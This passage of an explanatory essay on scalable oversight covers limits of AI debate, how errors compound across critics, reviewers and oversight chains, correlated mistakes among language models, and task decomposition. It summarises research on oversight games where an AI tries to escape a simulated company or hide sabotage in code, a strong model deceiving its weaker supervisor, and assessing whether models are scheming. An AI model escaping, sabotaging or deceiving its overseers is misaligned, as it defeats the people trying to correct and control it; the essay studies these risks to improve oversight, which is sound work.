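P is an imperfect model of a human judge. A commenter on Hubinger's essay points out that a person can solve small instances of a problem that is hard in general, but can't multiply a trillion numbers together, even though that problem is in P. Complexity classes describe how work grows with the size of a question, while a person has a fixed number of hours. A debate of polynomial length could still take years to read. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) proposes a measure of how much of a debate a judge has to inspect, since human time is usually among the largest costs.

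A judge also has to follow disputes about unfamiliar subjects. Irving and colleagues imagine a debate over a proof thousands of pages long, in which the final dispute is whether "the free functor" is unique. The debaters agree that it is the left adjoint of a forgetful functor, and that forgetful functors and left adjoints are unique. A judge who knows none of these terms can still see that the conclusion follows. Irving and colleagues expected readers to feel uneasy about relying on this kind of reasoning, and said only experiments could show whether people are good enough at it.

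*Debate Minus Factored Cognition* suggests that if arguments can mislead the judge, the extra turns may expose dishonesty without letting the judge settle harder questions. Debate might then settle only questions in NP. The PSPACE result needs a judge who accepts claims about enormous calculations unless someone successfully challenges them, rather than one who evaluates each claim on its merits. In the debate about primes, for example, the judge can't assess Alice's total and has to trust that Bob would dispute it if it were wrong.

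One safeguard is to let judges say they are unsure. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) had judges give probabilities for this reason, and says that in the worst case they could decline to rule unless one side has positively proved its argument. That requirement would give up some of debate's theoretical power, because many true claims have no proof that a judge can check directly.

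These results also assume unrealistically strong models. Another commenter on Hubinger's essay argued that real machines probably can't solve problems outside P, so they can't play perfectly, and arguments that assume perfect play don't show that a real system is safe. The reply was that it is still useful to know what a method would do at its best, just as engineers trust a learning algorithm more if they can prove that it would succeed with unlimited data. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) has since weakened the assumption with protocols in which an honest debater needs only a polynomial amount of computation.

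Finally, the formula takes the judge's standard as given. Whether a transit plan is worth its cost depends partly on who is judging, unlike whether 15 is prime. If a plan survives every objection, that shows only that nobody can talk the judge out of it. Irving and colleagues call their results "analogies only" and warn that these may not hold when people can't formalise the criteria they judge by. If a judge has a fixed prejudice against steel bridges, models of unlimited ability can work out exactly which designs that judge will accept, but they can't get the judge to accept a steel one.

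## How do errors build up as layers of evaluation are added?

The results from complexity theory assume that critics never miss a fatal objection. In practice, critics miss some, and judges sometimes accept bad objections or dismiss good ones. A new layer of evaluation corrects some of the mistakes below it but also adds its own.

### One critic and one reviewer

Suppose an AI critic reads reports on footbridges and raises one objection to each, even if the report is sound. When a report has a serious flaw, the critic finds it 70% of the time and otherwise raises an invalid objection. The judge accepts 90% of valid objections and 20% of invalid ones, and rejects any report after accepting an objection to it. (All the rates in this example are hypothetical.)

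Out of 100 flawed reports, the critic names a real flaw in 70, and the judge accepts 63 of those objections. The other 30 objections are invalid, but the judge accepts 6 of them. The judge rejects 69 flawed reports in total, 6 of them for the wrong reason. Out of 100 sound reports, the judge rejects 20.

Now add a reviewer, a second critic who examines every objection the judge has accepted and can overturn it. The reviewer defeats 60% of the invalid objections but also, by mistake, 10% of the valid ones. The share of flawed reports caught becomes

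$$0.7 \times 0.9 \times 0.9 + 0.3 \times 0.2 \times 0.4 \approx 0.59$$

and the share of sound reports rejected falls from 20% to 8%.

The reviewer removes more than half of the false alarms but lets through about ten more of every hundred flawed reports. Suppose that 100 reports in 1,000 have a flaw. Without the reviewer, the judge rejects 249 reports, and only 28% of them are flawed. With the reviewer, the judge rejects 131, and 45% of them are flawed. But the share of approved reports with a flaw, which matters more for a bridge, rises from 4.1% to 4.7%.

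The reviewer can't catch the 30 flaws that the critic missed, because it sees only the critic's objections. Even if the judge and the reviewer made no mistakes, they would catch only 70 of 100 flawed reports. A reviewer that also reads the report could do better by raising a new objection. Wen and colleagues' higher critics did see the original answers, but the models among them almost never reached the right answer when both of their inputs were wrong.

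### A second look at the work

The second critic could look for flaws in the report independently instead of reviewing objections. The judge would then reject the report if either critic's objection succeeded. The table compares the options, assuming that everyone's mistakes are independent, including the judge's mistakes about different objections.

| Arrangement | Flawed reports caught | Sound reports rejected |
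|---|---|---|
| One critic | 69% | 20% |
| One critic, with a reviewer | 59% | 8% |
| Two critics | 90% | 36% |
| Two critics, with a reviewer for each | 83% | 15% |

Adding critics finds more flaws but raises more false alarms, while adding reviewers reduces both. Using both finds more flaws than a lone critic, with fewer false alarms. In this example, a review layer is most useful when there are enough critics below it to find nearly all the flaws. But the 83% depends heavily on the assumption that the critics miss flaws independently. If both critics always miss the same 30 flaws, the second critic finds nothing new.

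### Flaws that every check misses

If three checks each miss 30% of flaws and their misses are independent, 2.7% of flaws get past all three, since 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.027.

Now suppose that no check can detect a tenth of all flaws. Perhaps none of the checkers knows that a crowd walking in step can make a footbridge sway. Each check still misses 30 flaws in 100, but these now consist of the ten undetectable flaws and 20 of the 90 detectable ones. All three checks miss the ten undetectable flaws and about one of the others, so about 11% of flaws get through instead of 2.7%. With seven more checks, 10% would still get through, whereas ten independent checks would miss only about six flaws in a million.

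Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, uses the same model to describe questions that every language model gets wrong. If a share $\pi$ of questions defeats every model, and each of $m$ models independently fails on a share $\alpha$ of the rest, then all of them fail together at the rate

$$\beta(m) = \pi + (1 - \pi)\,\alpha^m$$

Adding models shrinks the second term towards zero but leaves $\pi$ unchanged.

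Researchers usually measure how alike two models' mistakes are by their correlation, which is 0 if the mistakes are independent and 1 if they coincide completely. In the bridge example, the correlation between any two checks is only 0.26, which looks fairly harmless. Chen also proves that the correlations between pairs can't determine how often three or more models fail together. Suppose three checks each miss half of all flaws, and any two of them both miss exactly a quarter, so every pair looks independent. There could be no flaws that all three miss, or as many as 25%:

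- If a quarter of flaws escape all three checks, and each check alone misses another quarter, all three miss 25%.
- If a quarter of flaws escape nobody, and each of the three pairs of checks misses another quarter, all three never miss the same flaw.

Chen measured joint failure directly by giving 330 maths problems to 67 AI models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. There were 17 problems (5.2%) that every model failed. A standard statistical model based on the correlations between pairs of AI models predicted 2.3%. With only 17 such problems, the true rate could plausibly be from 3% to 8%, and an error in the answer key would look the same as a shared failure.

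The format of a question also made a large difference. Chen gave models 79 graduate-level science questions in two formats. With multiple choice, every question was answered correctly by at least one model, but when the models had to write their own answers, all of them failed on 10 questions. Guessing probably explains much of the gap, since at least one of dozens of models is likely to guess correctly from a few options. A critic looking for a flaw in a report has no list of options, so the written format is the closer comparison.

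### How alike models' mistakes are

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, developed a measure of similarity that allows for accuracy. Two models that are usually right will usually agree, which says little about whether they make the same mistakes. The measure therefore compares how often two models agree, $c_{\text{obs}}$, with how often independent models of the same accuracy would agree, $c_{\text{exp}}$:

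$$\kappa = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}$$

A score of 0 means the models agree no more than they would by chance, and 1 is the maximum. The measure counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement, and it uses the probability that each model gives to every option, not just its top choice.

Goel and colleagues then had nine models judge written answers from 39 others, without an answer key. Judges gave higher marks to models more similar to them, even after the researchers adjusted for those models' accuracy. For example, a large Qwen2.5 model marked 71% of a small Qwen2.5 model's answers correct but only 67% of a large Llama model's, although the Llama model scored higher on the multiple-choice version of the test (51% against 41%).

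They also compared 130 models with others of similar ability from different developers, and found that more capable models made more similar mistakes. This trend is awkward for oversight because people are likely to rely on AI judges most when the work is too hard to check themselves. Goel and colleagues note that their evidence is correlational, and that they could measure similarity only on multiple-choice questions.

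Larger studies found the same pattern. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found that when two models on one leaderboard of 71 both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. More accurate models shared wrong answers more often, even when they came from different companies. When one of these models served as the answer key for another, it marked a wrong answer correct whenever it would have made the same mistake, so weaker models looked better than they were.

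In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, even though 98.4% of the questions were answered correctly by at least one model. A vote discards a correct minority's answer, but a single critic with a valid objection can still persuade a judge who is able to recognise it. Critics can therefore be more useful than voters even if their mistakes are just as correlated.

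Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, estimated how much a panel of correlated judges is worth. If $k$ judges have an average correlation of $\bar\phi$ between their errors, they carry about as much information as

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\bar\phi}$$

independent judges. Kohli had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence followed from another or contradicted it, and took the majority view of 100 people as correct. The average correlation was 0.39, so the nine judges were worth about 2.2 independent ones. However many similar judges joined the panel, it could never be worth more than 2.6.

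When all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, while independent judges of the same accuracy would have been unanimously wrong on only about 0.02% of such questions. Asking the models to reason step by step made their errors slightly more correlated. The best single judge matched or beat the panel on all three data sets, but identifying that judge requires knowing the right answers.

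Kohli deliberately included questions on which people disagree, so some of the panel's "errors" may be reasonable minority opinions. That can't explain the whole result, because the nine judges were equivalent to only 2.0 independent ones on another test whose questions had definite answers. By a rougher estimate, ten human annotators were equivalent to between four and six independent ones.

### Shared bias or hard questions?

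*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026) questions whether models are as alike as these figures suggest. Two models can fail the same questions because those questions are hard, and choose the same wrong option because it is the most tempting. Jo and colleagues reanalysed two sets of leaderboard data, including the one behind the 60% figure, with a statistical model that allowed for the difficulty of each question and option. Most of the extra correlation disappeared, and some of it turned slightly negative.

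But researchers can't observe difficulty directly. They infer it from which questions the models get wrong, so a bias that every model shares looks like a hard question. Jo and colleagues also showed this. When they analysed OpenAI's models alone, the models didn't appear to be correlated, but a correlation between them emerged as they added other companies' models. They conclude that whether models appear correlated depends on the baseline and on which models are compared.

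Checkers may all miss a flaw because it is hard to find or because they share a bias from similar training data. The flaw reaches the judge either way, so the cause hardly matters to a judge who needs to know how many flaws get through. The cause matters more for choosing a remedy, because a more capable checker might find a flaw that is hard to find but may still miss one if it has the same bias as the others.

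### Does a different model make a better checker?

One precaution is to have another developer's model do the checking. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, tested this with 37 models on nine kinds of task, from sudoku to science questions. They measured how much accuracy would improve if a system kept generating answers until the checker accepted one. Accuracy improved least when models checked their own answers, somewhat more when they checked answers from models in the same family, and most when they checked answers from other families. Stronger models were better at checking other families' work but no better at improving their own, because they were more likely to accept their own mistakes.

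Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, found much less benefit. If two checkers wrongly accept shares $p_1$ and $p_2$ of false claims, and the correlation between their errors is $\rho$, then both accept the same false claim at the rate

$$p_1 p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

Suppose two checkers each accept 20% of false claims, and their errors have a correlation of 0.36. Both will accept 9.8% of false claims. Lowering the correlation to 0.26 reduces this to 8.2%. If the correlation stays at 0.36 but each checker accepts only 15% of false claims, both will accept 6.8%. Choosing more accurate checkers can therefore help more than choosing less correlated ones.

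Gorbett and colleagues measured a similar effect in 15 open models. Their checkers were simple classifiers that used a model's internal activity to classify claims as true or false. Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the rate of shared errors fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type of classifier, the rate of shared errors rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%, partly because some of the models that appeared only in mixed pairs were less accurate.

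Lu and colleagues' models judged answers that a model had written, while Gorbett and colleagues' models judged ready-made claims that none of them had written. A model seems to find its own kind of reasoning persuasive, so this difference may explain much of the disagreement between the two studies. In a stack of critics, every layer reads what another model wrote, so Lu and colleagues' result is probably the better guide. The best choice of checker also depends on the task. According to *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026), a model of the same size from another family was as good a checker as a much stronger model on one test of academic knowledge, but a stronger checker did better on trivia.

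Gorbett and colleagues also describe a way to detect some shared errors without knowing the right answers. They gave two models pairs of opposite claims, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is more than 72". If both models accept both claims, they must share an error. But if both reject the true claim and accept the false one, their answers are consistent and the method misses the error. On three data sets, 8% to 37% of the claims that a typical pair of models both accepted were false, but contradictions could prove only that at least 2% to 11% were false.

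### When each model oversees the next

The layers discussed so far all examine the same piece of work, but layers can also form a chain of models, as in recursive reward modelling. A trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then becomes trusted and oversees an even stronger one. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, call this nested scalable oversight.

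A second critic can make up for the first critic's mistake, but if one overseer in a chain fails, an untrustworthy model takes charge of the next step. If a chain needs all five of its steps to succeed, and each succeeds 90% of the time, the whole chain succeeds only 59% of the time.

The case for a chain is that each overseer is closer in ability to the model it oversees. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023) describes an early test in which a weak model labelled training data for a stronger one. Adding two models of intermediate size between them clearly improved results on chess puzzles, but helped only a little on language tasks and not at all at predicting which chatbot responses people prefer. The stronger models also copied some of their supervisors' mistakes, although larger models copied fewer. In *Super(ficial)-alignment* (2024), adding an intermediate model also improved results,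 and somewhat reduced how often the strong model deceived its supervisor.

Engels and colleagues tried to estimate how often a whole chain would succeed. They treated oversight as a game between an overseer and an adversary trying to defeat it, and used the Elo system, which chess players use to rate one another. If the overseer's rating is $E_G$ and the adversary's is $E_H$, the overseer wins with probability

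$$p = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(E_H - E_G)/400}}$$

Equal ratings give the overseer a 50% chance, a 400-point advantage gives it 91%, and a 400-point disadvantage gives it 9%.

Engels and colleagues gave every model two ratings in each game, one as an overseer and one as an adversary. They compared these with the model's general rating on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two chatbot responses. As general rating increased, they expected skill at a game to stay flat until a model was capable enough to play, then rise in a straight line, and level off once the model played as well as possible. Ratings in a simple counting game followed this pattern, and they used straight-line fits to estimate how well oversight would work in four more realistic games.

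| Game | Overseer's job | Who improved with general ability | Estimated success at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wargames | Stop an AI system from escaping in a simulated company | Mainly the overseer | 9.4% |
| Backdoor code | Spot hidden sabotage in a program | Mainly the adversary | 10.0% |
| Mafia | Work out which player is secretly the killer | Both, but the overseers more | 13.5% |
| Debate | Decide which of two debaters is right | Only the judge | 51.7% |

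The gap is the difference in general rating between the first overseer and the final model, and each estimate assumes the best number of steps. Debate's 51.7% is close to no oversight at all, because a judge who tosses a coin is right 50% of the time. The estimates for the other three games are far lower, but random moves would almost never win those games.

These numbers are rough. The models' general ratings spanned only 274 points, so the estimates for a 400-point gap come from extending the fitted lines beyond the data. The models were also following instructions to play a part, and a model that can describe an escape might not be able to carry one out. In the backdoor game, more capable adversaries won more often because they wrote more backdoors that worked, not because their backdoors were harder to spot.

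### Why a chain can have too many steps

Shorter steps make each game easier for the overseer, but they also add games that the overseer has to win. The best number of steps balances the two. As an illustration, suppose that a model's ratings as overseer and adversary both rise by one point for each point of general ability. Engels and colleagues' formula for the chance that the whole chain succeeds then becomes

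$$P(n) = \left(1 + 10^{(\Delta/n \,-\, A)/400}\right)^{-n}$$

where $n$ is the number of steps, $\Delta$ is the total gap in general ability, and $A$ is the overseer's advantage over an adversary of equal general ability. The table uses a total gap of 400 points.

| Steps | Gap at each step | Each step succeeds, 400-point advantage | Whole chain succeeds, 400-point advantage | Whole chain succeeds, no advantage |
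|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 400 | 50% | 50% | 9.1% |
| 2 | 200 | 76% | 58% | 5.8% |
| 3 | 133 | 82% | 56% | 3.2% |
| 4 | 100 | 85% | 52% | 1.7% |
| 8 | 50 | 88% | 37% | 0.1% |

If the overseer has a 400-point advantage, a single step is an even contest because the adversary's greater ability cancels that advantage. With two steps, the overseer is 200 points ahead in each game, which more than makes up for having to win twice. Adding more steps doesn't help further, because the overseer can't win more than 91% of games however short the steps get, and each extra game adds another chance of failure.

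If the overseer has no advantage, adding steps only makes oversight less likely to succeed. The overseer wins about half the time even against an adversary barely more capable than itself, and every step in the chain must succeed. Under the same assumptions, if the overseer's advantage is very large, the best chain has steps of about 174 points.

If overseers improve faster than adversaries, as in the Mafia game, more steps become worthwhile as the total gap grows. With backdoor code, overseers start ahead but adversaries improve faster, so two steps are best for a medium gap and one step is best for a large one. Engels and colleagues recommend designing oversight so that the overseer starts with an advantage and gains more from general ability than the adversary does.

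Their formula multiplies the chances of success at each step as if the steps were independent. But if a weak overseer can't recognise a certain kind of backdoor and trains the next overseer on its own verdicts, the next one may learn to miss it too. A more capable overseer might also notice a problem that an earlier one let through. Engels and colleagues acknowledge that dependence between steps could make errors worse or partly correct them, and their experiments tested each step only on its own.

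## How do errors build up when a task is split?

A chain of overseers fails if any link fails, and a task split into necessary steps has the same weakness. Splitting also adds errors of its own. A team of checkers who each read one page of the footbridge report could miss the mismatch between the steel on page 12 and the steel on page 80 in three ways:

- A leaf is wrong. The worker on page 80 misreads the grade.
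- Information gets lost between the pieces. Both workers read their pages correctly but report only that the page looks fine, so nobody sees the two grades together.
- Recombination fails. Somebody receives both grades and doesn't ask whether they match.

Better page-readers would prevent only the misreading.

### A hundred steps that all have to be right

Suppose a task has 100 steps, every step has to be right, and a worker gets each one right 99% of the time. If the mistakes are independent, the whole task succeeds about 37% of the time ($0.99^{100}$).

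Small improvements in the worker's accuracy therefore matter a great deal. With 99% accuracy per step, a worker has an even chance of completing 69 steps without a mistake. With 99.9%, it has an even chance of completing about 690. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) argues that progress that looks marginal on short tests can greatly increase the length of the tasks a language model can finish.

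Redundancy also helps. If three workers try each step and the majority wins, a step fails only when at least two of them are wrong, which happens 0.03% of the time. All 100 steps then succeed 97% of the time.

Now suppose that a tenth of each worker's errors come from a problem that causes every worker to fail, such as a badly worded question. All three workers then fail on one step in 1,000, and the chance of finishing the task drops to about 88%. The table shows the effect on longer tasks.

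| How the team handles each step | 100 steps all right | 1,000 steps all right |
|---|---|---|
| One try | 37% | 0.004% |
| Majority of three, independent errors | 97% | 74% |
| Majority of three, a tenth of errors shared | 88% | 29% |
| Unlimited tries, a tenth of errors shared | 90% | 37% |

With three workers voting, about four fifths of the remaining failures are shared, and adding more workers can't remove those. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) proves a general version of this limit for correlated agents.

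Repeated tries by one model are especially likely to share errors. *Model Capability Dominates* (2026) describes an attempt to fix this in competition mathematics by giving each try a different strategy, such as starting with small cases or working backwards. The attempt failed, and using a better model mattered more. Different models can share errors too. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), highly accurate frontier models acting as judges made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have.

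### When any one answer is enough

Some tasks succeed if any one of their pieces does. Suppose ten workers each search the same design for a fatal flaw, and each has a 30% chance of finding it. If they work independently, at least one finds it 97% of the time. Adding workers makes success more likely here, whereas adding steps that must all succeed makes it less likely.

Splitting a task can make flaws easier to catch but sound work harder to approve. Suppose a hundred checkers each read a different page of a 100-page bridge report, and a single objection is enough to reject it. If a flaw shows up on five pages, any one of those five checkers can catch it. But a sound report is approved only if all hundred checkers judge their pages correctly. If each checker independently objects to 1% of sound pages, the team rejects about 63% of sound reports. To avoid this, someone has to review the objections,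 which adds a layer of review on top of the split.

"Any one suffices" also works only if somebody can tell which answer is correct. The majority vote on Colombian law showed that a correct answer can easily be outvoted. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* concludes that reliability has to come from better models or from grounding answers in sources, not from consensus. A team can benefit from a single success when a correct answer is easy to confirm, as with a program that has to pass a test. For cases where it isn't, *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) proposes examining the reasoning behind the answers, so that a well-reasoned answer can be chosen even when it's in the minority.

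### A million steps without a mistake

One test of redundancy used the Towers of Hanoi puzzle with 20 disks, which takes at least 1,048,575 moves to solve. The player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. Leading models of 2025, working alone, were reliable only up to five or six disks.

In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) gave each move to a separate call to GPT-4.1 mini, a small and fairly cheap model. Each call received the rules, the strategy, the previous move and the current position of the disks. It returned the next move and the resulting position, which the system passed to the next call. For every move, the system repeated the call until one answer had three more votes than any other.

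If each try is right with probability $p$, the tries are independent, and the right answer has only one rival, then an answer that needs a lead of $k$ votes wins correctly at all $s$ steps with probability

$$P = \left(1 + \left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^k\right)^{-s}$$

The table applies this formula to the 20-disk puzzle.

| Lead needed | Whole puzzle right if 1% of tries are wrong | Whole puzzle right if 0.1% of tries are wrong |
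|---|---|---|
| 1 vote | 0% | 0% |
| 2 votes | 0% | 35% |
| 3 votes | 34% | 99.9% |
| 4 votes | 98.9% | Almost 100% |

When 1% of attempts are wrong, requiring the winning answer to lead by one more vote makes a wrong decision about 99 times less likely, so the system can handle a task roughly a hundred times as long. The necessary lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps. The system solved the puzzle without a wrong move.

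Voting this way depends on splitting the task into very small pieces. If each call had to produce 1,000 moves, with a 1% chance of error on each move, only about one answer in 23,000 would have every move right. Solving the puzzle would then cost over 10,000 times as much, according to Meyerson and colleagues' formula.

Small pieces also help because a model given only the current position has no record of earlier mistakes to imitate. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* reports that models become more likely to make mistakes when their context includes their own earlier ones. Larger models had the same problem, although letting models reason before answering reduced it.

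Shared errors still came close to causing trouble. Meyerson and colleagues discarded any answer that was very long or badly formatted, since both were signs that the model's reasoning had gone wrong. Answers over about 700 tokens were wrong around 10% of the time, compared with roughly 0.1% for shorter ones. When the researchers included the discarded answers, far more moves had two wrong votes in a row than chance would predict. Even with the filter, one move took 18 votes to settle. In both of the published wrong answers for that move, the model mistook the disk at the bottom of a peg for the one at the top. If that misreading had been more common than the right answer, more voting would only have made the system more likely to choose the wrong move.

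The puzzle was almost ideal for splitting. Everything a worker needs to know fits into a few lines, so nothing gets lost between steps. Each step has one right answer, and a program can tell whether two answers match. Recombining the steps only requires listing the moves in order. Most importantly, the researchers supplied the strategy. Meyerson and colleagues distinguish execution, which they tested, from insight, which they left for future work. They say it's unknown which important problems resist this kind of splitting. For the footbridge, similar voting could ensure that every sum is right, but it wouldn't reveal that the engineers forgot to consider crowds walking in step.

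A smaller experiment did let the model find its own split. Agents proposed ways to break a multiplication into two simpler problems, and other agents voted on the proposals, the answers and how to combine them. With enough votes, the system multiplied two five-digit numbers correctly every time and two six-digit numbers correctly 95% of the time. This is some evidence that voting can improve the split itself, though the model has surely seen a well-known method for multiplication.

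*On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents* (2026) compares the million-step system to an error-correcting code, in which frequent small corrections stop errors from accumulating. Its analysis doesn't extend to debate in general, where a message can be both persuasive and wrong.

### Details that never reach the top

In a tree of summaries, a detail reaches the top only if the summary at every level keeps it. If each summary keeps it 90% of the time, it gets through four levels 66% of the time. Noticing a contradiction, such as two conflicting grades of steel, requires both details. If they pass through separate summaries until the top of a four-level tree, both get there 43% of the time, even if no summary contains a false statement.

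Voting doesn't help much here. Three workers who summarize the same page will probably all leave out the grade of steel, because nobody has told them it matters. Keeping every detail that any of the three mentions would preserve more, but the summaries would soon be too long to be useful. A flatter tree loses less, since a detail that passes through two levels survives 81% of the time, but each merge has to cover more material and may drop more of it.

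Xu and colleagues, whose experiments on long documents came up with the book summaries, give a formula that separates lost information from the other two kinds of error. They measure how much of a perfect score a system keeps, and write it as a product:

$$\rho_{\text{sys}} = \rho_{\text{task}} \times \rho_{\text{agg}} \times \rho_{\text{model}}$$

$\rho_{\text{task}}$ is the share of a perfect score that the best possible combiner could reach if every worker filled in its report perfectly. It falls below 1 when the report format omits something the answer depends on. $\rho_{\text{agg}}$ is the share of the best combiner's score that the actual combiner reaches with the same perfect reports. $\rho_{\text{model}}$ is the share of the actual combiner's score that remains when real workers, who make mistakes, write the reports.

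Suppose the system's score is the product of three factors, 0.9, 0.95 and 0.8, where the 0.8 reflects the workers' mistakes. The system keeps 68% of a perfect score. Flawless workers would raise this to 86%, and any further gain would have to come from changing what the workers report or how their reports are combined.

Xu and colleagues couldn't measure the three factors directly, so they inferred them from how scores changed with the size of the chunks and the instructions. Having a model plan what each worker should report improved results on two tasks compared with simple instructions, which points to losses in recombination. Letting neighbouring chunks overlap by 1,000 tokens made little difference, which suggests that the information wasn't lost mainly at the cuts. They could also find a good chunk size by testing each candidate on ten documents, but this required reference answers,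 which an overseer of new work usually doesn't have.

### Losing a vote by adding it up

Recombining answers can introduce errors even when it looks like simple counting. *Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models* (Krishnamaneni and Kurni, 2026) calculates the exact error rate of a majority vote among nine workers who answer yes or no and are each wrong 20% of the time. If their errors are independent, the majority is wrong 1.96% of the time.

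If the nine workers are split into three groups of three, and each group's leader passes on only the majority verdict, the final verdict is wrong 3.02% of the time. That is about 1.5 times as often as when all nine votes are counted together, although each worker is as accurate as before. For example, if two workers in each of the first two groups vote yes and everyone else votes no, two of the three leaders report yes. Yes then wins, even though five of the nine workers voted no. If the leaders pass on the vote counts instead, the extra errors disappear.

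Krishnamaneni and Kurni then add shared evidence that is bad in 10% of cases. In those cases, each worker is wrong 80% of the time, which raises the overall error rate of the nine-vote majority from 1.96% to 11.57%. Suppose a reliable checker, wrong 2% of the time, can review about a quarter of the cases. The obvious choice is to send it the close votes, which leaves 7.9% of verdicts wrong, compared with 9.1% when cases are checked at random.

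But checking close votes first is worse than checking at random if the bad evidence misleads each worker 90% of the time. It leaves 10.0% of verdicts wrong, compared with 9.4% for random checks. Checking unanimous votes first works best and leaves 6.7% wrong. About 24% of unanimous verdicts are wrong here, because bad evidence is one of the main reasons all the workers agree. All these rates are assumptions, and a real overseer wouldn't know which case applied without checking a sample of unanimous verdicts.

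### Teams with and without a central checker

A coordinator who checks the workers' pieces before they go into the final answer should stop some errors from spreading. *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) puts the chance of failure at no more than $n$ times that of one worker when $n$ workers do independent pieces and nobody checks them. With 100 necessary steps, each succeeding 99% of the time, the task fails 63% of the time. If a coordinator catches and corrects three quarters of the errors, it fails only 22% of the time.

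Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared teams of AI agents with single agents on six kinds of task, including financial analysis, web research and programming. They ran 260 combinations of task, model and team structure, and gave teams and single agents the same total token budget. In the independent teams, the agents never communicated, and the system simply joined their outputs.

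| Structure | Tasks solved | "Error amplification" | Coordination failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 46.6% | 1.0 | None possible |
| Independent agents | 37.0% | 17.2 | 0% |
| Agents who debate as peers | 47.7% | 7.8 | 3.2% |
| Agents with a central coordinator | 46.3% | 4.4 | 1.8% |
| Coordinator plus peer discussion | 45.2% | 5.1 | 12.4% |

The amplification figures estimate how much extra work came from agents failing to coordinate, based on the tokens in their records. They are not ratios of failure rates, because a single agent already failed 53% of the tasks and no team could fail 17 times as often. Independent teams failed about 1.2 times as many tasks as single agents, in line with the range of 1.1 to 1.3 that Kim and colleagues give for such comparisons. Once they accounted for other features of the teams, the amplification figure no longer had a statistically significant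 effect on performance.

The error rates are better evidence that checking helps. Teams with a coordinator or peer review made 22.7% fewer factual errors on average than single agents, while teams whose agents worked independently made 4.6% more. Coordinators were particularly good at preventing lost information, as agents overlooked something already established 8.3% of the time with a coordinator and 24.1% when working independently.

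Fewer errors didn't lead to more solved tasks on average, probably because checking used up much of the fixed budget. A team with a coordinator took almost four times as many turns as a single agent. Results also varied widely by task. The coordinated team did 81% better than a single agent on financial analysis, where agents could research separate questions, and 50% worse on planning in the game Minecraft, where each step depends on the last.

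A coordinator can also spread errors. In *From Spark to Fire*, Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) introduced a false claim into two systems with a central coordinator. The claim reached every agent when it started with the coordinator, but only 10% to 16% of agents when it started with a worker. In their wider tests, giving some agents the role of reviewer didn't reliably stop the spread. More capable agents may not solve this problem. *Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology* (2026), a position paper, argues that large models in a group tend towards near-total agreement and rarely correct earlier mistakes, while small models stay more independent.

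### Leaves that still need judgement

Each disk move has one right answer, but nobody can look up the answers to many of the questions that oversight depends on. Bowkis and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute argue in a May 2026 paper that this undermines decomposition where people may need it most.

Bowkis and colleagues consider a plan in which AI agents gradually take over the research needed to show that the next AI model is safe. The final product is an overall safety assessment, which estimates the probability that the next model isn't scheming (covertly pursuing a hidden objective). They assume that the agents aren't scheming either, but argue that the assessment could still be badly wrong, because individual findings may contain unnoticed errors or sound findings may be combined incorrectly.

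Splitting the assessment into subtasks should make errors in the findings easier to catch. But debate, iterated amplification and recursive reward modelling are all said to assume that one person can judge each subtask clearly and correctly. Suppose researchers train a small model to deceive people and then show that a detector catches it. In one of the smallest subtasks of the safety assessment, a judge must decide how much this reveals about a larger model that nobody trained to deceive. Experts may well disagree, and asking separately how similar the models are and how similar the deception would be just gives them two more things to disagree about. If the judge overrates the experiment, any assessment that relies on it may be wrong.

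Scientists often make such misjudgements, and later results usually expose them. Most nineteenth-century physicists believed in an aether that carried light, until experiments and Einstein's theory led them to give it up. Bowkis and colleagues think safety research can't rely on this kind of correction, because an overly optimistic assessment could lead a developer to deploy a dangerous model before anyone finds the mistake.

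Bowkis and colleagues still consider decomposition useful as long as each subtask is easier for people to judge correctly than the whole task. That condition seems too weak when the verdict depends on every subtask. Suppose a judge gets the whole question right 70% of the time and each of ten subquestions right 95% of the time. If the verdict needs all ten answers to be right and the errors are independent, the judge gets all ten right only about 60% of the time, even though each subquestion is much easier than the whole. Matching the original 70% would take about 96.5% accuracy on each subquestion. This is the least favourable case, since a verdict that weighs several considerations can still be right despite a mistake about one of them. Having several judges vote on each subquestion could also reduce errors, but not if they share the same wrong intuition.

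### Ten papers that rest on one assumption

Bowkis and colleagues' other objection applies even if every leaf is right. They imagine ten papers that each provide evidence that the next model isn't scheming. Treating the papers as independent evidence makes scheming look very unlikely, but all ten may assume the same theory of how AI models come to behave as they do. If that theory is wrong, all ten could fail together.

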